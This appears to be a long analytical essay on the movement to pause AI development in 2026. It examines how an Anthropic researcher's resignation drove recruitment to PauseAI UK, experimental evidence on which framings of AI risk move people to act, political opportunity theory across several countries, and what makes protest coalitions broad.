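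On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. He added that some executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed the same fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, went public that night. Another was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

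Foot soon combined the two warnings, writing of a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Hubinger had given that probability for the period to 2036, and the earlier date came from Coxon.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings and got far less attention, so Lichtenberg (2026) asked what was different in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One possible reason is that Coxon gave up Anthropic equity by resigning. He left two months before he would have received any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. His colleagues' agreement and the recent break-ins may have helped too. These explanations are easy to find afterwards, and Kuran would say that nobody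 could have known beforehand which resignation would provoke such a reaction.

Coxon's description of his colleagues resembles preference falsification, and the quick support he got from two of them looks like a small cascade. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had already made the concern inside these companies public.

Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. In Klandermans and Oegema's terms, Coxon had reached an enormous number of people without inviting them to anything. PauseAI UK had an invitation ready, and within about a week it was protesting outside Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, September 15, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) puts it a day later. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her astrophysics studies on hold,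 helped organize an emergency protest after the resignation.

The number of people who joined PauseAI UK is much less certain. Foot gave no source for the figure of tens of thousands, and Miller spoke only of "huge numbers". Foot also gave no attendance figure for the Downing Street protest, so the best available measure of how many recruits later turned up is the reported crowd of about 1,000 at the November 21 rally. The table gives the share of September recruits who attended that rally under two assumptions: that everyone there had joined in September, or that 300 were earlier supporters, the same number as marched at the peak in February.

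| September sign-ups | Share attending if all 1,000 were new | Share attending if 700 were new |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 90,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

So at most about one recruit in twenty came, and probably fewer. In the Dutch study, about 7 percent of the sympathizers whom organizers had reached went to the demonstration, compared with 40 percent of those who had intended to go. The September recruits' turnout was therefore closer to that of sympathizers who had heard about a protest than to that of people who had decided to attend. This is roughly what Centola's research would predict for people who joined because of a stranger's post. Some recruits may also have lived too far from London to come.

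PauseAI UK may also have been too small to turn more of its sign-ups into marchers. If it still had only about 20 regular volunteers in September, each would have had at least 1,000 sign-ups to look after. Steady growth at Miller's seven-month rate would have drawn roughly 710 people to the rally without them, so tens of thousands of sign-ups may have added only about 300 marchers.

### Whether organization must come first

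Da Rui and Fournes argue that an organization must exist before a trigger event. They draw on Mark and Paul Engler's idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than a movement's usual supporters suddenly take part. Such moments are short, so a group that forms after the trigger may spend the whole time finding volunteers and agreeing on a demand.

The German anti-nuclear movement shows how valuable preparation can be. Activists had long planned to form a 45-kilometer human chain between the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant and Stuttgart on March 12, 2011. The Fukushima disaster began the day before, and about 60,000 people came. They could join a protest that already had organizers and a date.

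Skeptics accept that organization helps but doubt that years of small protests are a good way to build it. They think large protests follow heavy media coverage, and that a group that keeps drawing a few dozen people may mostly convince bystanders that its cause is fringe. The movement against Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, held huge protests in 2010, but its regular Monday protests began with four people in October 2009, and opponents had collected more than 60,000 signatures two years before that. Some wrongly cite it as a movement that started big, though its protests did stay small for only a matter of months.

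The Women's March is a better example for the skeptics. Teresa Shook, a retired lawyer in Hawaii, proposed it on Facebook just after Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 8, 2016. Roughly half a million people marched in Washington on January 21, 2017, 74 days after the election. PauseAI UK's November rally also took place 74 days after its trigger event, but it drew about 1,000 people despite three years of earlier protests. The election had angered tens of millions of people, many of whom were already politically active, so the difference in size does not measure PauseAI's competence. The Women's March did depend on organization, but much of it came from experienced activists, who soon took over the planning, and from established groups such as Planned Parenthood, which supported the march.

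Something similar happened after Coxon's post. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on October 20, six weeks later, and quoted Hubinger's warning in its appeal. It listed 18 partners, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Most of these groups exist for other purposes, but they already had members and staff, and they could take up a freeze on AI without having spent years protesting for one.

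PauseAI's early work may have mattered most because it made the group's name known. Miller considers name recognition and a high ranking in search results crucial, because they help people who become frightened of AI find PauseAI without advertising. Small protests helped when newspapers covered them. A good website and someone to answer journalists' calls might have achieved much of this with less work.

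## Which framings of AI risk move people to act

Campaigners can present AI as a threat to human survival, to jobs, to children or to a town's water supply. Two recent studies compared such messages, and in both, messages about human extinction were the least effective at making people willing to act. But the pause movement's largest wave of sign-ups, in September 2026, followed warnings of extinction.

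### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into three tasks. Activists use diagnostic framing to identify a problem and who is to blame for it, prognostic framing to propose a remedy, and motivational framing to give people a reason to act.

Opponents of a data center can give a diagnosis, a remedy and a reason to act in one sentence: a company wants the town's water, the council can refuse permission, and the vote is on Tuesday. The pause movement's diagnosis is that companies are racing to build systems they can't control, and its remedy is a treaty. The movement has more trouble explaining how one more person at a rally would help bring about a treaty.

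People may act because a problem is severe or urgent, because they think they can do something about it, or because they feel a duty to act. These motives can work against each other. *Prognostic Framing*, a set of NPTEL course notes, quotes Benford and Snow's finding that anti-nuclear activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to deal with it. Some AI safety advocates are trying to avoid this. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) lists seven projects that many people could help with.

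Snow and Benford use "resonance" to mean a frame's ability to appeal to its audience. They think it depends partly on credibility, meaning whether the claims fit the evidence, whether activists act consistently with their claims, and whether people trust the speaker. It also depends on how close the issue is to people's values and daily lives. A data center planned nearby may therefore resonate more with residents than human extinction, which nobody has experienced.

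An ideology, such as socialism or environmentalism, is a broad and fairly stable set of beliefs and values. Snow and Benford explain in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology* that framing is something activists do, often with ideas from an ideology. A socialist and a religious conservative could both frame AI as the work of reckless companies.

Framing is a kind of persuasion that often connects an issue to something people already care about, without changing their factual beliefs. It may be most of the persuasion the pause movement needs. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Other polls, with different questions, have found that most people consider such a catastrophe unlikely.

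Days after MIRI's advertising campaign began in November 2026, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the campaign's video says superintelligence threatens everything people love but never explains what superintelligence is or why it would do so. rcc argued that the video therefore mostly convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI could kill everyone, so the video may not need to explain it.

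### How well the theory predicts

Framing theory has been better at explaining a movement's success afterwards than at predicting it. Researchers often call a frame resonant because the movement that used it grew, and then cite the resonance to explain the growth. The encyclopedia entry *Resonance, Frame* says that frames resonate because people find them convincing, appealing or familiar, which does little more than define the term. Benford (1997), who helped found the field, criticized it and thought systematic empirical studies were overdue.

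Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by judging a frame's qualities separately from its results. Daniel Cress and David Snow did so in a study of 15 homeless people's organizations in eight American cities between 1984 and 1992. They recorded whether each group had a clear diagnosis of the problem and a clear remedy, along with four other conditions: whether it was viable as an organization, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies and worked in a city with an agency that supported homeless people. They then looked for combinations of the six conditions that went with success. Thiem's documentation of the data lists the four kinds of success as representation, resources, rights and relief.

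Cress and Snow found that viable organizations with a clear diagnosis and remedy were the most likely to win something. Disruption helped some groups but not others, depending on local politics. The study is good evidence that clear framing matters, but it compared only 15 groups on six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations were not observed. It also measured what the groups won from their cities, not how many people they recruited.

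### The Social Change Lab experiment

Randomized experiments can test recruitment more directly, because the groups that read each message differ only by chance. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, ran one on 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the experiment, recording its plans before collecting the data. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, had described a split-sample design, in which different people read about different harms from AI, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk.

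Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm. The proposal's examples of action were signing a petition and joining a campaign group. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index and human extinction scored lowest.

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

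The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the strongest one. A score of 14 therefore probably does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. Extinction might have moved a fair number of people and still come far behind the environment.

The experiment measured action as well as stated intentions, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That overall share does not show which harms led people to sign, and supporting regulation is a much weaker commitment than supporting a pause.

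Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits the theory, since people need someone to be angry at, and a good diagnosis identifies someone to blame. It also fits Social Change Lab's earlier view, in Waging Nonviolence (2025), that grievances, and above all anger, are the first of five ingredients of a successful movement. But the experimenters randomly assigned harms, not emotions, so people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. Participants were also more willing to act on current harms and on harms to people they felt responsible for.

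According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. That doesn't mean the issue would draw people to protests. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated the news in the week of the February 2026 London march, and Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons in an early speech there. But none of the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about the dispute had been following it. They often brought up data centers and water use instead.

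The ranking of harms may change with the news. Participants expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. The experiment also took place six months before the extinction warnings of September.

### The case for concrete harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had already advised campaigners to talk less about extinction, for three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of runaway AI progress seem unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

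Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and a third author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They have a professional interest in showing that better messages would help. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, and they hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

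An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. On average, each person saw each message a little more than three times.

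Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the messages clearly, but it can't show how strong any of them is. Every question has one winner and one loser, so some messages would have scored below zero even if all 18 moved many people to act. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what campaigners could say about it. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score considerably, while the other two mental health messages averaged about zero.

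The American and British studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in the American test and scored only 58 in the British one. The American test did not include the environment. Focus groups are another reason for caution about the jobs framing, because participants cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to political action.

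Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their psychological explanation from research on other subjects. The movement against nuclear weapons is a problem for it, since fear of nuclear war brought out enormous crowds. They reply that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it means that a danger to everyone can mobilize people once they can easily imagine it.

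*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports this view with an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim made people more concerned about AI risks, apparently because the stories were more vivid. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Campaigners could therefore make a catastrophic risk more concrete without changing the subject to jobs or water.

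In a separate experiment, Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation. The effect was similar whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist, which is slight evidence against the theory's emphasis on trusted speakers.

### Experiments in which extinction messages worked

Extinction messages change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

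In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from harms like bias and misinformation, which is a common worry among critics of such warnings. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

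Reading a whole article may also raise concern. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of readers said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned, and 56 percent became more supportive of regulation. People who have just read an argument may report such changes partly to please the researcher.

AI experts were harder to persuade. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), they became slightly more concerned on average after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

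All these studies measured beliefs or support for policies. Their results are compatible with the Social Change Lab result, because a message can make extinction seem more likely without giving anyone a reason to go to a protest. Most of the studies also showed people only one side of the argument, while the public hears several. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on news articles, social media posts and interviews with AI professionals, describes a continuing contest between people who frame AI as something to slow down and those who frame it as something to speed up. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that hearing opposing frames together often weakens the effect of either alone.

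### The case for talking about extinction

Supporters of messages about extinction can cite the surge of sign-ups in September 2026. No message about jobs or data centers has brought a pause group a comparable surge. But the surge was not an experiment, and the same warnings might have had little effect if printed on a leaflet.

They can also argue that a movement does not need to appeal to the average person. Miller hopes to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about one British adult in 5,500. If exactly 10,000 people would dedicate themselves to the cause after hearing about extinction, a random sample of 3,467 adults would include fewer than one of them on average. The Social Change Lab experiment could not have detected such a small group, so its result is more relevant to organizing a mass march than to recruiting a few dedicated volunteers.

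Stated willingness is a weak guide to turnout. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, and found that behavior changed only about half as much. In the Dutch peace movement, six in ten of those who intended to demonstrate stayed home. This gap weakens the evidence for every message, and it would favor warnings about extinction only if people who respond to them follow through more often. They might, since a person who believes that everyone could die has a strong reason to make time.

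A message about jobs or water may also recruit people who do not want a pause. A town that objects to a data center may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that pressure over chatbots and children might produce only age limits.

The Social Change Lab scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the scores were proportional to the number of people who would act, so that the environmental message brought in about seven recruits for every one the extinction message did. If all the extinction recruits wanted a pause, the extinction message would produce more pause supporters only if fewer than 14 percent of the environmental recruits came to want one too. If only half of the extinction recruits wanted a pause, that threshold would fall to 7 percent. So the environmental message could produce more pause supporters even if most of its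 recruits never came to want a pause.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that campaigners could avoid the problem by talking only about extinction. He thinks arguments about loss of control are too complicated to sustain a mass movement on their own, and that most public support for AI regulation comes from other worries. If he is right, any large movement would include many people who joined for other reasons, whatever its leaders talked about.

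### A test that would separate the two views

The two sides could settle much of this with a field experiment. A pause group would advertise the same rally for a pause to everyone, but randomly assign some people to see an advertisement about extinction and others to see one about jobs, children or the environment. The organizers would count how many people from each group came and how many were still volunteering six months later. The advertisements about concrete harms would bring more people to the rally if such harms recruit better even for a pause, but might get more clicks and fewer attendees if they mostly attract people with other aims.

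LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a similar trial for climate protest, run with Extinction Rebellion UK, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The trial compared urgent appeals with polite invitations and measured engagement with local climate events.

A test of attendance would have to be larger. Suppose one person in 1,000 who sees an advertisement signs up, and one in 20 of those comes to the rally. The organizers would need to show each message to about 460,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one draws twice as many people as the other. About 23 people who saw the weaker message would come, and about 46 who saw the stronger one.

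A cheaper experiment could have people read a message and then offer them two real petitions, one for a pause and one for ordinary regulation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured real petition signing alongside attitudes in two experiments with more than 14,000 people, so petition signing can be measured at that scale. The proposed experiment would show whether worry about jobs or water leads people to support a pause, but not whether those who sign would ever attend a march.

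## When political systems are open to pressure

A large, well-organized rally can still change nothing if nobody in power has a reason to respond. Some researchers therefore study a movement's political opportunity structure as well as the movement itself. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) quotes Tarrow's view that features of the political environment encourage collective action by changing people's expectations of success.

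Five such features come up most often. Access is the range of official ways to influence a decision, such as elections, courts and referendums. Alignments are unstable when voters or parties are switching sides, which makes politicians more eager to win people over. Elite allies are people inside institutions who take up a movement's cause. Elite divisions can produce such allies, because the losing side may look for outside support. Repression makes taking part harder or riskier.

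### Protest in partly open cities

Eisinger (1973), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, compared the idea that protest is most common where people have no other way to be heard with the idea that it peaks in partly open systems. On the second view, protest seems hopeless or dangerous in a closed city and is unnecessary in a fully open one. In a partly open city, people have some hope of success but find the usual methods too slow.

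According to Eisinger's 1972 working paper of the same title, his assistants read local newspapers from May to October 1968 in 43 cities with between 100,000 and one million people, and found 120 protests aimed at local government. He left out riots, although Meyer and Minkoff later described his work as a study of riots. Three or more protests took place in 65 percent of the cities with an elected mayor, compared with 31 percent of those run by an appointed manager. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common where fewer people had managerial jobs, which Eisinger took as a sign that few people had the skills and status needed for influence. The cities with the most protest were therefore open in some ways and closed in others.

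This fits a peak in the middle only loosely. Three features of local government (who ran the city, how voters elected the council and whether parties appeared on the ballot) together explained 17 percent of the variation in protest. Eisinger compared different cities at one time, so he did not observe what happens when a city's government becomes more open. He found that officials met or spoke with protesters in 58 percent of cases but made concessions in only 15 percent.

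### Four nuclear programs

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It considers how open each political system was to outside demands, and adds a second dimension, how well the state could carry out its policies. In his theory, openness mostly determines a movement's tactics, and the state's capacity has more influence on what the movement can win.

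| Country | Openness to demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Expected tactics | Expected effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Official channels | New policies |
| United States | Open | Weak | Official channels | Stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Few concessions |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation and official channels | Stalemate |

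Events broadly matched the table. France built most of the reactors it had planned, while Sweden held a referendum in 1980 and then decided to phase out nuclear power. American and West German opponents delayed many reactors without winning a new energy policy. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German environmentalists used the courts, the federal system and laws on nuclear waste to cause delays. But Kitschelt had only one country for each combination and already knew how the conflicts had turned out, so the match is weak evidence that his scheme could predict a new case.

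The scheme also needs care when applied to AI. A weak state helped opponents of nuclear power because governments wanted reactors built, and opponents only had to obstruct construction. Private companies build frontier AI, and a halt would require governments to make and enforce rules. A weak state may therefore help people who want to block a data center but hinder those who want a treaty.

### Tests and objections

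Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the nuclear comparison to 18 countries and measured how much of each country's nuclear program had not gone ahead by the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Conflict among political elites correlated most strongly with a movement's impact, and public opinion also mattered. The strength of the movement and the instability of elections made no significant difference. The openness of the political system made a significant difference only when Kolb removed the four countries that had not yet introduced nuclear power when protests began. Opponents in those four countries did especially well, perhaps because their governments had little spending to write off.

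That last result suggests that a ban on superintelligence should be easier to win because it would stop something that does not exist yet, but companies have already invested enormous sums in the hope of building it. Kolb's correlations do not show what caused what, since strong protest can itself divide politicians.

Meyer and Minkoff tested the theory on Black civil rights activism between 1955 and 1985. They distinguished political openings specific to civil rights, such as a president's attention to the issue, from general ones, such as close elections. The specific openings predicted protest better. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 15 percent less protest, perhaps because people with representatives of their own had less need to march. These estimates are rough, because the full models of protest each used nine variables to explain only 31 years of data.

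Protest was more frequent and federal civil rights funding was higher under Democratic presidents. But few of the other conditions that encouraged protest were also associated with more funding. Meyer had earlier found that American activists against nuclear weapons reached the widest audiences when government policy was most hostile to them and they were least likely to get what they wanted. Movements may therefore find it easier to recruit at times when they are less likely to change policy.

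Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, objected that researchers could stretch the concept of political opportunity to explain anything. If an opportunity is whatever helps people act together, it is true by definition that movements need opportunities. If it is one of a few listed features, the list is too short to explain particular movements, and researchers add to it. One study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting his policies there. Tilly (1999), in *Wise Quacks*, replied that leading researchers already knew about these problems and that Goodwin and Jasper's remedies would make protest harder to explain.

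The objection still has merit. For example, Kitschelt classed West Germany as closed, but it ranked among the most open countries in the sample on Kolb's index, which includes federalism and the power of the courts.

To forecast with the theory, forecasters need to specify in advance which features count, how to measure them, which outcome they should affect, in which direction and by when. Otherwise, they can choose whichever variable fits what happened. For example, a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president in January 2027. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, found that divided government created openings for protest, which suggests more American protest in 2027. Meyer and Minkoff's result for Democratic presidents suggests less, while their result for Democratic majorities in Congress suggests more.

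### Divided elites in the United States

The clearest opening for political pressure in the United States is disagreement among the people who build and oversee frontier AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 employee letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Its senior signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

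The employees argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to use that option yet, so ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their demand.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

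David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies were seeking rules to serve their own interests. The worry is reasonable, because testing and paperwork cost a big developer relatively little and could keep smaller rivals out. But a rule can benefit the companies that asked for it and still slow them down.

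Kolb measured disagreement between and within political parties over nuclear power itself, whereas the loudest dispute about frontier AI is between executives who want a regulated pace of development and a White House adviser who opposes their plan. Neither side wants a halt. Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, but a bill from two members is far from a party's position.

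Movements can also apply pressure through American courts. In November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in San Francisco to freeze new models. Opponents of nuclear power also used lawsuits to delay American reactors.

### Industry money and the midterms

The AI industry has financed a countermovement. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored the industry's agenda and oppose those who did not. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the network's backers. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public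 First, a rival network that favors AI regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that (42 percent) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, but he said the spending had helped draw attention to AI. His defeat could discourage other politicians from challenging the industry, although it is impossible to tell from one primary how much the money mattered.

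Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent only $7.4 million on those races by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

The results in November were poor for the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with 73 percent of their money in those races going to the losing side. The groups won many other races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that they were always going to win those.

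However, the Republicans the industry backed may have lost because of a Democratic landslide rather than because voters rejected the industry's money. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counted at least seven Senate seats that had changed hands and cited an NBC projection of at least 258 Democratic seats in the House. Many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. A fair test would compare the Republicans the industry backed with similar Republicans it did not.

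AI did matter as an issue, mainly through data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes candidates of both parties competing to oppose them. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro and his Republican challenger ran advertisements accusing each other of favoring data centers. But in a Fox News poll that Alexander cites, opponents of data centers mostly objected to their energy and water use, and far fewer mentioned a dislike of AI. The elections therefore did more for AI opposition in general than for the pause movement.

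The new Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Even if all 258 House Democrats supported a pause, they would need 32 Republicans. The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments, such as September's White House Accord, so a binding halt before Trump leaves office in January 2029 would probably require him to change his mind.

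### Britain, the European Union and China

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, while a bill like Sobel's seldom passes without the government's help. In Kitschelt's terms, Britain is fairly closed and strong, like France, so campaigners mostly need to persuade ministers. They got some encouragement on the day of PauseAI UK's September protest, when Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" from people developing the technology, as Foot reports. She mentioned guardrails and work with international partners, but not a halt. Britain could restrict Google DeepMind's work in London, but it has little power over companies that train their models elsewhere.

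The European Union has more points of access, because the European Commission, the European Parliament and national governments all help shape its laws. According to Transformer, safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies pushed for testing and transparency requirements that became part of the EU's AI Act in 2024. But the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU also cannot stop an American company from training a model, although it can keep that model out of its own market.

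China is the most closed of the four. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. A public campaign for a pause would therefore be risky even if officials liked the idea, and there is no known campaign on the mainland.

The lack of protest is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Some prominent Chinese scientists share the movement's concerns. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, joined Bengio and others in Beijing in calling for red lines that AI development should not cross. The Chinese state has great power over the country's companies, so it could probably enforce a halt quickly if its leaders wanted one. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether those leaders disagree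 with each other about AI, which makes opportunity theory almost useless for forecasting Chinese policy.

### A window or a substitute

Disagreement among American elites could be giving the pause movement an opportunity. Kolb found that opponents of nuclear power did best where politicians were divided. Insiders can also lend the movement credibility that it would struggle to gain by itself, because warnings from people who build the technology are hard to dismiss as ignorant. Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI UK more recruits than three years of protests had.

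Elites may instead be taking up a milder demand while keeping the movement outside. The sociologist William Gamson called it "preemption" when a group's opponents grant some of what it wants without accepting it as a legitimate participant. A law based on Amodei's plan could reassure worried voters while development continued, with companies and their chosen experts working out the details. Meyer and Minkoff found that civil rights protest fell as federal funding and Black representation rose, so a partial victory could shrink the pause movement too. Its most committed members would probably keep protesting, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is very different from a halt until AI is safe, but many of those who joined in September might stop.

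For now, the milder demand seems to have more support. The employees, Amodei and Haigh all took the danger seriously, and none of them called for a halt. But their warnings have given the pause movement an audience it did not have a year ago, and a politician who accepts that AI development may need slowing is closer to supporting a pause.

Events in 2027 should make it clearer which is happening. If the window is real, a party leader or committee chair might endorse a conditional halt, or legislators might ask pause groups to help draft a bill. If pacing is replacing a pause, Congress would probably hear mainly from executives and professional evaluators, and turnout at pause rallies would fall once a pacing law looked likely. The milder rules might then have few organized defenders against repeal. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which safety advocates working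 inside government had helped win.

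## What makes a coalition broad

Congress needs votes from both parties to override a veto, so a pause movement that appealed to only one party could not enact a bill that Trump vetoed. The movement therefore needs a broad coalition, in which different kinds of groups act together on a shared demand.

A coalition's breadth is different from its size. The crowd at the San Francisco march in March 2026 was "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The London march three weeks earlier was only somewhat larger, but it brought together climate activists, illustrators and people afraid of human extinction.

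Agreement in polls does not make a coalition broad, because people who share a concern may want different policies and may never meet. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among those concerned, a Republican worried about children's chatbots may want age limits, while a Democrat worried about artists may want stronger copyright law.

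### Why groups join forces

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the research and finds five things that help coalitions form: ties between members of different groups, suitable organizational structures, compatible beliefs and identities, political threats or opportunities, and resources.

Existing ties between organizations and activists are among the best-supported explanations for why some coalitions are broad. A study of Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war, found that past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organizations joined. People who belong to several groups are especially useful because they can explain each group to the others. In Berlin, feminist organizations never joined a strike by day care workers, partly because no one in them had the connections to argue the strikers' case.

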